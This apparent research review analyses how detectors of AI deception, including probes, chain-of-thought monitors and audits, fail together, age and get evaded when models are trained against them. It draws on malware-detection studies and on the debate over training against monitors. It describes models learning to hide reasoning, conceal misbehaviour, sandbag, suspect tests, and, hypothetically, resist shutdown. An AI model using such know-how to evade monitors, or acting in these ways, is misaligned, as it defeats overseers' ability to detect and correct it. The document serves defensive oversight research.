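Whether several monitors catch what one misses may depend more on what they read than on who made them. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that monitors approving payments tended to fail together when they relied on the same record, and that counting independent records worked better than counting the monitors' votes.

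### Which audits to combine

This suggests that three probes are a weaker ensemble than one probe, one training-based test and one language model that reads transcripts. The three probes all need the model to represent its deception in a form that a small classifier can read. If it doesn't, they are likely to fail together. The training-based test depends on whether a few correct examples bring out a hidden ability, and the transcript reader depends on what the model writes. A single change in the model is therefore less likely to defeat all three kinds of detector.

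None of the studies of correlated errors compares audits as different as these, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Extra probes may still help, since Wong and colleagues found that training against one probe left activations at more distant layers largely unchanged. However, studies disagree about how much learning to evade one activation monitor helps a model evade others.

Disagreement between audits can also be useful. In the sandbagging game, Cedar's outputs looked innocent but its probe scores were high. An auditor who followed Smutz and Stavrou would have treated that conflict as a reason to test the model further.

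However, combining different kinds of evidence doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. In the same game, all three kinds of audit made the innocent Baobab look suspicious, so even a rule that required them to agree might have judged it guilty. Different audits can also miss the same problem. On AuditBench, tools that read activations did worse on models that had been trained more strongly against confessing in conversation.

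A training-based test gives one result for a whole model, while a transcript reader scores individual outputs. A transcript reader with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 100 of 10,000 outputs from a perfectly honest model. So before applying any of the three rules, the developer has to decide how many flagged outputs it takes to count against the model.

### Training against the whole ensemble

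A developer could also penalise a model whenever any detector in an ensemble flags its answer. In the example with three independent detectors, all three miss a bad answer 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for one detector. Training therefore has 25 times fewer unflagged bad answers, produced by chance, to reinforce. An accurate probe helped keep Cundy and Gleave's models honest for much the same reason.

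When a developer trains a model against detectors A, B and C, any bad behaviour that still earns reward has to get past all three. If the developer had trained against A alone, and learning to evade A had not helped the model evade B or C, those two would still have caught 96% of the bad answers that A missed. After training against all three, a clean result from any of them is no longer independent evidence that the behaviour has gone.

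In Li and Li's tests on the older dataset, their ordinary ensemble caught 97% of malware altered to evade other detectors, but only 36% of malware altered to evade the ensemble itself. Those alterations relied on access to the ensemble's internal workings, whereas a model in training usually gets only a reward, so the drop in detection could be smaller for language models.

Training against more detectors therefore makes evasion harder to learn, but any evasion the model does learn will work against more of them, and fewer independent detectors will be left to reveal it. Adding another detector of the same kind afterwards may not catch the evasion, because evasion that works against one detector can also work against similar ones, as it did among Wong and colleagues' language model judges.

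## Does the defender keep any lasting advantage?

Most of the experiments described so far stop after one round, in which a model or a malware writer learns to evade a detector and researchers count what other detectors still catch. In real use, the defender can retrain the detector and the evader can adapt again, so the measured detection rate may not hold. Malware researchers have studied this contest for years, and their results help show which of a model developer's advantages would last.

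### The order of moves

The malware contest runs in rounds. A company deploys a detector, and when malware writers notice that fewer of their programs get through, they change them until they get past it. The company collects the new programs, works out which are malicious and retrains the detector, which starts the next round.

Whichever side moved last has the advantage until the other responds. Malware writers can respond quickly because they can test their work against existing detectors. *Trident* (2026) describes malware developers who submit early versions to public scanning services and revise them until no product flags them. The defender can't test a detector on malware that doesn't exist yet, so it has to wait for new samples and then for someone to label them. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day arrive at Google's app store, while an average company can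 review about 80 a day by hand.

Cost affects how long each side keeps going. Suppose a malware writer spends $10 on each new version and half of the versions get past the detector, so each success costs $20 on average. A better detector that stops nine versions in ten raises the cost of a success to $100. But if automation then cuts the cost of a version to $1, a success costs $10, half of what it cost before the detector improved.

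Some defences, such as installing updates and limiting who can access a system, don't depend on recognising the attack, so they are largely unaffected when attackers learn to evade detectors.

### How quickly detectors age

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that published results greatly overstated how well malware detectors worked. Many researchers had mixed apps from different years before splitting them into training and test sets, so a detector could learn from malware that appeared after the malware it was tested on. Because malware comes in families of similar programs, even one later relative in the training data can help the detector recognize a test app as malware.

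An extended study by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), also called *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. They used the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged apps that are malicious. Drebin, a well-known detector, scored 0.85 when the training and test apps both came from a mix of years, but 0.47 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on later ones. A neural network using the same features fell from 0.84 to 0.36.

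Kan and colleagues found that Drebin's monthly F1 score averaged 0.72 in the first year after training, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. The loss was mostly due to missed malware. Over the four years, precision averaged 0.75 and recall averaged 0.39. They tried to compensate by training on a larger share of malware, which makes a detector more likely to flag an app. Recall rose to 0.54, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053, and F1 improved by only 0.01.

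If a company retrained Drebin every year, and each new version aged like the first, F1 would average about 0.72 instead of 0.50. Later evidence suggests that this is optimistic. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, trained detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The first four rows below give F1 scores for one design, LightGBM, and the last row is for a different method that the researchers updated every month with 400 newly labelled apps:

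| What the detector uses | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the app's files | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Behaviour when the app runs | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Which functions call which | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Best combination of these | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Contents of files, with monthly updates | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

The detector that watches behaviour got worse over time at least as much as the others, even though malware still has to do its damage. Combining the three kinds of evidence helped in the later years, but Kamol and colleagues picked the best combination separately for each period, which overstates the benefit. The scores also varied a lot from year to year.

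Monthly updates made the largest difference, and a company that can review 80 apps a day could produce the 400 labels for each update in only five days. Even with these updates, the score fell by a quarter. A second updating method did far worse, ending at 0.21. Collecting more old examples does not replace collecting new ones. *LAMD* (2025) reports that extra training data from the original period improved detection of similar apps but not of apps that had changed substantially.

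#### Evasion is only part of the cause

*LAMDA* (2025), which introduced a dataset of more than a million Android apps for studying this problem, names malware writers' adaptations as the most significant cause of ageing. But Kamol and colleagues found that innocent apps had changed more since 2013 than malicious ones had, especially in how their functions call one another. Android and the tools programmers use also change, so some of the ageing would happen even if no one were trying to evade detection, though the measurements don't show how much.

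Smutz and Stavrou treated disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of evasion, but ageing also makes that sign less reliable. Kamol and colleagues measured agreement among three detectors, one for each kind of evidence, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero by 2024. A defender who still relied on these detectors would see disagreement so often that it would be little help in identifying evasion.

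McFadden and colleagues found that the benefit of hardening a detector against evasion fades as evaders gain new options. They also found that retraining the detector on newer software can undo that benefit unless the defender combines retraining with hardening.

A detector that learned less from old samples might stay accurate for longer. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that runs an app and judges its behaviour without training on the malware collection. The system's accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. However, the models behind the agents may have learned from text written after 2021, including reports about this malware, which would repeat the mistake that Pendlebury and colleagues identified. The system also caught only about 77% of malware from 2021, partly because some malicious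 behaviour never started during the run.

#### Noticing that malware has changed

Defenders would like to know when a detector needs retraining before it misses malware. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes changes in the malware from the effect of those changes on a detector. A malware family can change considerably without evading the detector, so a defender needs to monitor both.

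Tupadha and Stamp (2021), in *Machine Learning for Malware Evolution Detection*, looked for changes in 15 families of Windows malware. For each month, they trained a statistical model on the order of instructions in that month's samples, then used every monthly model to score the same set of early samples. A sudden jump in the scores suggests that the malware's code has changed. This and three related methods found likely changes in most families, often at similar dates. In two families, Tupadha and Stamp found nothing they could interpret.

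No record exists of when the malware writers changed their code, so the agreement between methods is the main evidence that the dates are right. A simpler classifier sorted samples accurately, but its internal weights fluctuated so much from month to month that nothing could be learned from them about the malware. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) instead compares the rules that decision trees learn at different times, which are easier to read than weights.

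### When evasion gives the evader away

A change that hides malware from one detector can expose it to another. *Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (Kwon, Srinivas and colleagues, 2016) describes Beewolf, a system that looks for programs that secretly download other software. It identifies them by their network activity rather than their code. It looks for groups of downloaders on different computers that repeatedly contact the same web domains within a few days of one another, which suggests that someone is controlling them remotely.

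Kwon and colleagues ran Beewolf on records of 33.3 million downloads from 2013. More than 92% of the groups it flagged had delivered malware or unwanted software, and fewer than 5% were innocent. These figures are not true and false positive rates. Nobody had a full list of malicious campaigns, so the researchers couldn't tell how many Beewolf missed. When Beewolf and antivirus products flagged the same downloader, Beewolf was usually earlier, with a median lead of 165 days.

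A malware writer could try to escape Beewolf by frequently repacking the downloaders, which changes the files without changing what they do, so that no version is active long enough to form a pattern. But each version would be on fewer computers, and antivirus products treat rare, constantly changing files as suspicious. The writer could instead spread the downloads over many more domains. Kwon and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $4,000 a month for 500 downloaders, and little-used domains also attract suspicion. Beewolf can also search for groups starting from the domains, and evading that search requires the opposite changes.

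Kwon and colleagues argued this but did not test it against anyone trying to evade Beewolf. Their data give it some support. Malicious groups introduced a new downloader every 5.8 days on average, compared with 11.8 days for innocent groups, so rapid change already distinguished the two. The defender gains most from pairing detectors when evading one makes the other more effective, which doesn't follow merely from the detectors making independent errors.

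#### Evasive conduct as a sign of malice

Some malware checks whether it is running on an analyst's machine and hides its harmful behavior if it is. Zandi, Rampersaud and Kharraz (2025), in *An In-Kernel Forensics Engine for Investigating Evasive Attacks*, ran malware on physical computers and on the simulated ones that analysts often use. Of the about 5.3 million files that 34,438 samples wrote, 75% appeared only on the physical machines and 17% only on the simulated ones. A few samples that write huge numbers of files could account for much of this gap, but the result suggests that analysts who use only simulated machines miss much of what malware does.

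Defenders can search for the evasive behavior itself. In *FV8*, Pantelaios and Kapravelos (2024) modified the part of a web browser that runs JavaScript so that it also runs code that would otherwise wait for a condition, such as a day having passed. They found at least one evasive technique in 164 of 200 browser extensions known to be malicious, but in only 15% of 9,899 malicious packages from a library of reusable code. The absence of evasive behavior is therefore weak evidence that code is harmless.

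They then examined 39,592 extensions that nobody had checked, flagged 423 and confirmed by hand that 110 were malicious. Those 110 had about two million users. Roughly three in four flagged extensions remained unconfirmed, so the signal was too weak to justify removing extensions automatically. It was still useful for deciding what to review, since it reduced the number of extensions to check by 99%.

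Many false alarms arise because developers of harmless programs also have reasons to hide things. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021) gives the example of games, whose makers use anti-piracy tools that disguise code and resist analysis. Ordinary Windows functions also make some of the same checks as evasive malware, so the study counted a check as evasive only if it came from the program's own code, not from a standard Windows library.

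Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program's code until it runs, causes a similar problem. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes that companies use it to speed up downloads and protect their code. But most packed files in the usual training data are malicious, and *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) warns that a classifier can learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware.

As with sabotaged research projects, this problem is worse because malicious scripts are rare. Pantelaios and Kapravelos cite findings that 25% of malicious JavaScript is disguised, compared with 0.5% of the code on popular websites. At those rates, if one script in 1,000 were malicious, fewer than 5% of disguised scripts would be malicious.

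This kind of detector also needs updating. *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors* examined 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019 and found that the use of evasive techniques rose only slightly, but the techniques changed a great deal. The defender does keep one lasting advantage, because a malware writer who drops evasive techniques to look innocent becomes easier to catch by ordinary analysis.

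Language models have a comparable signal. Anthropic found that features associated with concealment were active while early versions of Claude Mythos Preview obscured what they had done. Before relying on such features, a developer would need to know how often they activate for innocent reasons, such as keeping a user's secret or writing a story about a spy.

### Training detector and evader against each other

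In malware research, attackers and defenders usually adapt months or years apart. In *RADAR* (2023), a study on detecting AI-written text, Hu, Chen and Ho instead trained a rewriting model and a detector together. The rewriter was rewarded when the detector classified its text as human-written, and the detector then trained on the rewriter's latest output. The resulting detector did better than earlier ones, especially on text that another model had rewritten.

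Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, note that methods with repeated rounds like this work but need a lot of computing. They tried a single round. Their detector sorts a text into four classes: human writing, human writing with light AI editing, human writing that AI has reorganised, and text written entirely by AI. They trained one version on unaltered text and another that also saw text altered by a rewriting model. The accuracy on news articles, with GPT-4o as the AI writer, was:

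| Test set | Trained on unaltered text | Also trained on altered text |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98% | 99% |
| Including text rewritten once | 77% | 95% |
| Including text rewritten up to twice | 67% | 93% |
| Including text from a rewriter not used in training | 62% | 87% |

One round of training recovered most of the loss, even against an unfamiliar rewriter. Adding twice-rewritten text to the training data brought little or no further benefit. The extra training also lowered accuracy from 94% to 91% on test articles written by another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.

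The defender moved last in this experiment, which makes its position look better than it would be in a continuing contest. The rewriters stayed fixed while the detector improved. If Zhao and colleagues had then trained a rewriter against the improved detector, accuracy might have fallen again. *RADAR* let the rewriter keep learning during training, but its detector also stopped changing when training ended, and anyone who could query it afterwards could train a new rewriter against it.

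This is much closer to a language model's training than the malware contest is. When a developer trains a model against a fixed detector, the model adapts to the detector, but the detector isn't updated in response. Updating it throughout training could help it keep up with the model's changes, but only if someone can keep supplying correct labels. Zhao and colleagues could do so because they knew how they had produced each text, whereas a developer looking for hidden deception doesn't already know which outputs are deceptive.

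### How a model developer's position differs

#### Advantages that last

A developer decides when training stops, so it can always audit a particular version of its model after that version's weights can no longer change in response. An antivirus company never has this advantage, because malware writers can release a new version at any time. The developer loses the advantage if it responds to a bad audit result by training the model further on that result.

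The developer also keeps the weights, so it can read activations, retrain a copy, and compare the model with versions saved earlier in training. To do the same, an antivirus company would need access to the malware writer's computer, with every abandoned draft on it. Tupadha and Stamp had to use samples with uncertain histories to infer when malware changed, whereas a developer could run the same prompts on every saved version and look for sudden changes, without knowing in advance which outputs were bad.

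A developer with access to a model's weights may still lack tools good enough to use that access. On AuditBench, the investigator had tools that read activations, but these stopped helping on models trained more strongly not to confess. The developer therefore has lasting access to the weights but must keep improving its tools to benefit from it.

The developer can also discourage evasion with a KL penalty, which penalizes the model during training for moving away from its original behavior. An antivirus company has no similar way to penalize a malware writer for changing a program. Cundy and Gleave found that a high enough penalty kept their model honest. The developer has to choose the size of the penalty again for every training run, and a high penalty may also slow the learning the developer wants.

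#### Advantages that need continual work

A malware writer can test each draft against a scanner, but a developer can deny its model this feedback by keeping a detector's verdicts out of training. This advantage could be large, since repeated attempts greatly increased evasion in the malware experiments on transfer. But the developer has to keep enforcing the separation. Anthropic believed it had fixed almost all the cases in which reward code could read the chain of thought, then found more.

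Private audits also lose some of their value over time. An antivirus company has to distribute its product, so malware writers can get a copy, while an AI developer can keep its audits private. However, language models learn from public text, including papers that explain how audits work, so a capable model might recognise a type of test it never trained against. Claude Mythos Preview already seemed to suspect some tests without mentioning this in its reasoning.

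A model that suspects it is being tested may still not know how to pass. For example, it may have read that auditors use probes without knowing which layer a particular probe reads or what that probe responds to. The general method is hard to keep secret for long, especially if researchers publish it so that others can check it. The exact prompts, examples and thresholds can stay private for longer if the developer keeps audit transcripts out of later training data and replaces tests that leak.

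Detectors will also become less accurate as models change, even if no model learns to evade them. A new model may write differently and represent the same ideas differently, just as harmless apps came to differ from what detectors had learned in 2013. The developer can retrain a probe on each new model and measure its false positive rate again. By telling the model to lie, the developer can also produce labelled examples much faster than an antivirus company can. These may be the wrong examples, though, since Cooney and colleagues found that detectors that worked fairly well on models told to lie did much worse on models trained to deceive.

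#### Where the developer is worse off

A developer's own training can create both a model's bad behaviour and the pressure to hide it, and training against a better detector may just teach the model to hide it better. The developer can remove this pressure by leaving the detector out of training, while an antivirus company has no such control over malware writers. The developer then needs another way to remove the behaviour.

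Defenders also tend to discover missed malware eventually, for example when victims find their files locked, or when several products flag a file that they all missed a month earlier. These discoveries provide labels for retraining and show how badly the old detector was doing. Kan and colleagues could measure Drebin's decline only because later antivirus verdicts showed what it had missed. A language model's hidden behaviour may never produce such clear evidence, so a developer could keep using an outdated detector without noticing that it was failing. Building new model organisms for each generation of models is a partial substitute, but it tests the detector only on flaws that somebody thought to plant.

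A miss may also do more harm with an AI model than with malware. Thousands of malware writers work separately, so a detector that misses one malware family may still stop the others. An AI developer may run a single model for millions of users. If its audits miss a flaw in that model, every copy has the flaw, and the model could do a great deal of work before the developer has another chance to catch it.

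## Should detectors be used in training, and which should be kept out?

When an audit finds that a model lies or cheats, the developer can use the detector that caught it to train the behaviour away. AI safety researchers disagree about whether developers should do this. Nearly all accept that it can backfire, so they argue about how often it will and whether the developer could still tell if it did.

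### A ban on training against oversight

The best-known answer is the ban Zvi Mowshowitz set out in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He separates a model's output from the method that produced it, which a developer can study by reading the chain of thought or the activations. Under his rule, the developer may train on the output, but never on the method or on anything learned from the tools used to study it. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior, and training on the results teaches the model to defeat them.

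The ban also covers indirect use. Suppose a developer reads chains of thought to find loopholes in its training tasks, then closes them. Training never penalizes the model's reasoning, but the hacks that survive are the ones its reasoning didn't reveal. OpenAI acknowledged this risk in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, although it expected the pressure to be very slight and had found no evidence of the effect. Mowshowitz counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects this model or another one as a violation. Few developers would leave a known loophole open, so nearly all of them break the rule by that standard.

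Developers also have commercial reasons to break it. Users like to see a model's reasoning, so companies have a motive to train it to look presentable, and shorter reasoning is cheaper to produce. Mowshowitz suggests showing users the full reasoning only if a separate check shows it is safe to do so, so that developers don't have to train the reasoning.

The ban is weakest where it separates outputs from methods, because a developer who obeys it can still lose the chain of thought as evidence. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways in which training only on outputs can make reasoning misleading. The first is the spillover from answers to reasoning that Marks, Drori and colleagues observed. The second occurs because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

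*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the view of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who objects even to training against detectors of bad outputs, because such training rewards bad behaviour that looks good. His view is consistent, but it would rule out most of the methods developers now use to make models helpful and harmless, since those methods reward answers that a person or another model approves of.

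Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, responding to OpenAI's work, agreed that developers should probably leave the chain of thought alone, but warned against treating this as a solution, since a capable enough deceptive model could avoid writing its deception down.

### Keeping some audits in reserve

In July 2026, a researcher at Aether, a group that studies how different monitors are related, argued that the ban is too broad. Developers can't measure good behaviour directly, so all alignment training relies on some imperfect substitute, such as a judge's rating. On this view, developers can use any substitute in training, including a probe, as long as they keep other measures, uncorrelated with the ones used in training, to check the result.

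Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed the underlying rule that a developer should keep at least one test of what a model is really thinking, and anything remotely similar to that test, out of training. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate, but would prefer to have several such tests.

Machine learning researchers routinely apply this held-out principle to data, setting some aside to check that a model has learned something general. The principle is harder to apply to audits than to data because nobody has a standard way to decide whether two detectors are "remotely similar".

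*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is more permissive. Its author thinks that training against several strong and diverse detectors may be safe, and that developers should probably use some of them in training, perhaps many. A commenter objected that a developer who trains against everything cannot tell whether good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour was the more likely result, because only a measure kept out of training could show that.

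The author replied that people can also reason about a training set-up in advance, and that parents rarely leave a lesson untaught just to test whether the rest of the upbringing worked. The parenting analogy is not very reassuring, because models learn where a detector's mistakes are by being rewarded thousands of times according to the same fixed test, and parents don't reward children that way.

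The author would use detectors to train out sloppy work and reward hacking, but would probably not release a model caught scheming (secretly working against its developers). The same commenter worried most about that training, because if developers keep adjusting the chain of thought for everyday product reasons, it may no longer reveal scheming when that matters.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes another kind of reserve, an earlier version of the model. A developer that trains a model on interpretability tools would run its evaluations on the version saved just before that training, trust the new version no more than the old one, and publish both. This is easy to do and keeps the training from affecting the audit. But if the old version does badly, the developer still won't know whether the later training fixed the problem.

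### Is the behaviour easier to give up or to disguise?

Other researchers think the danger depends on what the detector reads, because training tends to lower the detector's score in whichever way is easier. If a model could barely function without the internal feature that the detector picks up, that feature would be hard to disguise, and dropping the misbehaviour might be easier. If the feature is incidental and the misbehaviour is useful to the model, training would probably disguise the feature and keep the misbehaviour.

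One supporter of this view gives the example of a model that resists shutdown because staying on helps it reach its goals. Training against a simple probe on a few internal features would not be robust, because the motive is strong and the model could represent it in other ways. A method that captured the deep structure of the model's thinking, and steered it away from a less important bad habit early in training, would probably last. The same writer advises critics to ask developers why they expect the detected feature to outlast the misbehaviour, and predicts that developers will almost never have a good answer.

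Neel Nanda similarly argues that if a model can do well only by breaking the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If the model has an acceptable alternative, the detector only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to adopt, which is much easier to achieve. This fits the contrast between the hallucination experiment, where a model could always retract a doubtful claim, and the experiments in which an undetected lie got a higher reward than the truth. But it is hard to know before training which option will be easier for the model, so developers still need a held-out audit to find out if they guessed wrong.

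*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) describes one set-up in which the detector might keep working. Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz that straightforward training of this kind is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models. His exception is modelled on the human brain, which he thinks stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must read beliefs and turn them into reward. That reward changes what the person wants, but it doesn't directly rewrite the belief, so it doesn't push the belief into a form that this part of the brain would miss.

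Language models have no such separation. The closest equivalent in the experiments is the frozen copy of the model that Prasad and colleagues ran their probes on, because training could not change its activations. Byrnes also added a correction that applies to both cases. If the system already has a deceptive plan that does not trigger the alarm, and happens to try it, the reward will make it more likely to try that plan again.

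### The case for studying it anyway

Nanda mainly argues for research on training on a model's internals, not for using it immediately in the largest models. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes him as saying that some things developers care about may be much easier to specify using internals than behaviour, such as whether the model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew someone was watching. He sees no reason in principle why training on behaviour should be fine and training on internals forbidden, and thinks only experiments can settle the matter.

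He thinks some training of this kind is riskier than others. Penalising a model for adding needless error handling to its code would probably do little harm to a lie detector, but training against deception could do much more.

He is also wary of retraining a probe every hundred steps or so. After training against a fixed probe, a developer can probably build a new one that works, but repeated retraining may teach the model to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read. Mowshowitz expects models to evade a constantly updated monitor much as they would a fixed one. If they are right, developers would do badly to copy malware defenders, who constantly retrain their detectors, because this could make a whole class of detectors ineffective instead of just one.

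Critics of Nanda's post mostly agreed that the questions were worth answering but worried about how the answers would be used. One argued that AI companies reverse the burden of proof by using any technique that helps until someone shows that it causes concealment. Nanda thought that large companies were unlikely to rebuild their training software to read model internals any time soon, because it would be so much trouble. Others replied that a probe used only to set the reward would take a few days to add. They also pointed out that reward models, which have been used in training for years, are very similar to probes, since many apply a simple classifier to the last layer of a language model.

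The dispute became more pressing because Goodfire plans to use interpretability tools to work out what a model would learn from a given piece of training data, then intervene so that it learns something else. Critics say this would avoid the usual problem only if the developer could interpret everything the model was about to learn. Otherwise, they say, the training pressure would shift to the parts that nobody understands. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer.

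Nanda also doubts that interpretability should be the final check. He knows of no lie detector that he trusts, and when he wrote, he regarded the use of such tools in published safety assessments as experimental. Banning training against a tool that doesn't work restricts the developer for no benefit. But the tools have improved, and a developer that trains against them now may find it harder to build good ones later.

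### How strongly do audits fail together?

Much of this disagreement depends on how much training against one detector weakens the others, which can be measured. If the others still work, a developer can use some detectors in training and audit with the rest. If they all get worse together, training against even one is dangerous.

The Aether researcher points out that detectors can be correlated because they share blind spots from the start, or because they get worse together when someone trains a model against one of them. The second effect, transfer, determines whether a held-out audit still works. Shared blind spots are much easier to measure, but two detectors that miss different lies today could both fail once the model changes how it lies.

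A detector's overall accuracy doesn't help much with either question. *A False Average* (Shiromani and Richter, 2026) found that a model's actions alone were enough to identify about 77% of reward hacks in one collection, so a chain-of-thought monitor's accuracy there mostly reflects cases that a monitor reading only the actions would also catch.

#### Does training against one probe spare the others?

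A developer must choose the reserve probe before training starts. Some defenders of training on internals say that it ruins the probe used in training but not other, uncorrelated probes. This helps the developer only if "uncorrelated" refers to something that can be checked beforehand, such as whether the probes read different layers. If it means that the probes don't get worse together, the claim is true by definition and can't guide the choice.

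Wong and colleagues give the best evidence for that form of the claim, since training against a probe at one layer left more distant layers largely unchanged. But a probe at a distant layer would not help if the model learned to write text that all the probes misclassify. The studies that trained models specifically to evade activation monitors got different results for how far the evasion spread.

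One of Nanda's critics expects reinforcement learning to damage other probes more than adjusting the model directly against a single probe would. Direct adjustment can exploit that probe's quirks, whereas a model that learns only from rewards may find a more general way to avoid detection. In tests on learned malware classifiers, the evasions that Song and colleagues found using only a classifier's verdicts did transfer to other classifiers better than those that Suciu and colleagues calculated from a classifier's internals. But the two studies differed in too many other ways to settle the point.

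#### Are probes less alike than readers of the chain of thought?

The Aether researcher thinks it is safer to train against probes than against chain-of-thought monitors, partly because probes differ more from one another. A developer can keep probes trained on other data or at other layers out of training, and can train new ones afterwards. If training moves reasoning out of the text and into the activations, no monitor that reads only the text will find it.

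This last point is strong, and the proof by Anwar and colleagues about uninformative reasoning supports it. The evidence that probes differ more is weaker. In the study by Wong and colleagues, held-out judges seemed to degrade much more than held-out probes, but the judges' figures include the effect of changes in the model's answers, and the comparison across layers excludes it. The probes that Gorbett and colleagues tested on different models were no more independent than the models' stated answers.

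A fair test would train one model against a probe and another against a monitor that reads the chain of thought. Researchers would then run several held-out detectors of both kinds on equally bad outputs from each model and compare how many of those outputs the detectors still caught.

The Aether researcher's other reason for preferring probes is that people can read chains of thought but not activations, so a probe penalty doesn't damage anything human auditors were using. This is less true now that auditors at Anthropic use tools that translate activations into words. Nobody knows how reliable those descriptions would be after training against a probe.

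### Repeated selection also uses up an audit

A developer can keep a detector out of every reward and still wear it out by using it to decide which models to keep. Suppose that half of all training runs produce a model that conceals bad behaviour. An audit passes 20% of those models and all of the others. Out of 100 runs, 50 honest models and 10 concealing ones pass, and 40 concealing ones fail. What the developer does about failures changes the risk:

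| What the developer does | Releases a concealing model | Releases an honest model | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no audit | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Rejects a failing model and stops | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Retrains until a model passes | 17% | 83% | 0% |

Of the 60 models that pass, 10 are concealing something, which gives the 17%. This probability is the same whether the developer would have stopped or tried again if the model had failed. Stopping lowers the overall risk because the developer sometimes releases nothing.

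The audit may be much less useful after selection. It caught 80% of concealing models at the start. If it missed the other 20% because they hide in a way it can't detect, running it again will catch none of them and add no information. If it missed them because of an unlucky choice of prompts, a second run with new prompts would catch 80% of them and cut the risk from 17% to about 4%. A developer who knows only that the model passed can't tell which explanation is right.

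So far, each new run has been an independent draw, but in practice a developer looks at why a model failed and changes something. Suppose the changes favour the kind of concealment that the audit misses, and 60% of concealing models now pass. Then 30 of every 80 passing models conceal something, or about 38%. If the developer instead finds and fixes the cause, so that only one run in ten produces concealment, the figure drops to 2 in 92, or about 2%. A model can pass the audit in either case, so the developer needs some other reason to believe that a change addressed the cause.

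Selection is still a much weaker pressure than a penalty in training, as MacDermott argued. If 60% of runs pass, the developer needs fewer than two runs on average, so the audit usually produces only one or two pass-or-fail results. In reinforcement learning, a detector can produce thousands of results in a single run, and each one changes the model.

But the effect can build up over time. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares it to natural selection. Developers use interpretability tools to remove the bad behaviours the tools detect, further training for ability produces new ones, and the cycle repeats until the remaining bad behaviours are mostly ones the tools miss. This can continue across generations only if each new model inherits something from the last, and developers do train new models on text written by older ones. A developer can slow the process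 by saving one audit for the final release decision and using others to guide day-to-day work.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and it kept this policy after finding that it had sometimes graded them by accident. The policy is important to OpenAI because it has so far relied partly on chains of thought to make its models monitorable, and it calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

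The aim covers only grading in reinforcement learning, so developers can still shape the chain of thought in other ways. For example, OpenAI has trained models to imitate reasoning about its safety rules, a method called deliberative alignment. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the reasoning less useful to a monitor. The aim also doesn't limit how often a developer may retrain a model after a monitor finds something, and it doesn't mention probes.

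Probes matter more now that companies use them to monitor working systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is activation probes, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and then people. It treats as a separate problem how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide. If the later layers look mainly at what the probes flag, activity from a model that had learned to evade the probes would rarely reach those layers, so the probes would be a bad choice for a training penalty.

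Anthropic is moving in the same direction, partly because reasoning text is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

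Anthropic also wants these tools to catch misbehaviour during training, which leaves open how to respond when they do. Anthropic could stop the run, repair the training task, discard the flagged examples or penalise the model, and each response would put a different amount of pressure on the model to evade the tool. The same kind of tool helped to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, so using it to steer training could weaken a later audit. Clear rules matter because, according to Redwood Research, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to training pressure as a result of unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training.

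The industry's shared guidance is looser. In its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI developers, describes chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of defence, most useful against harms that require complex reasoning. It recommends that developers publish evaluations of how monitorable their models are, which would let outsiders see any decline between models.

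The Frontier Model Forum also recommends that developers prefer, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice". That condition is seldom met, because customers like presentable reasoning, and the recommendation leaves each company to decide how much monitorability to give up for it. The recommendation also covers only the chain of thought, so a company could follow it fully while training against every probe it has.
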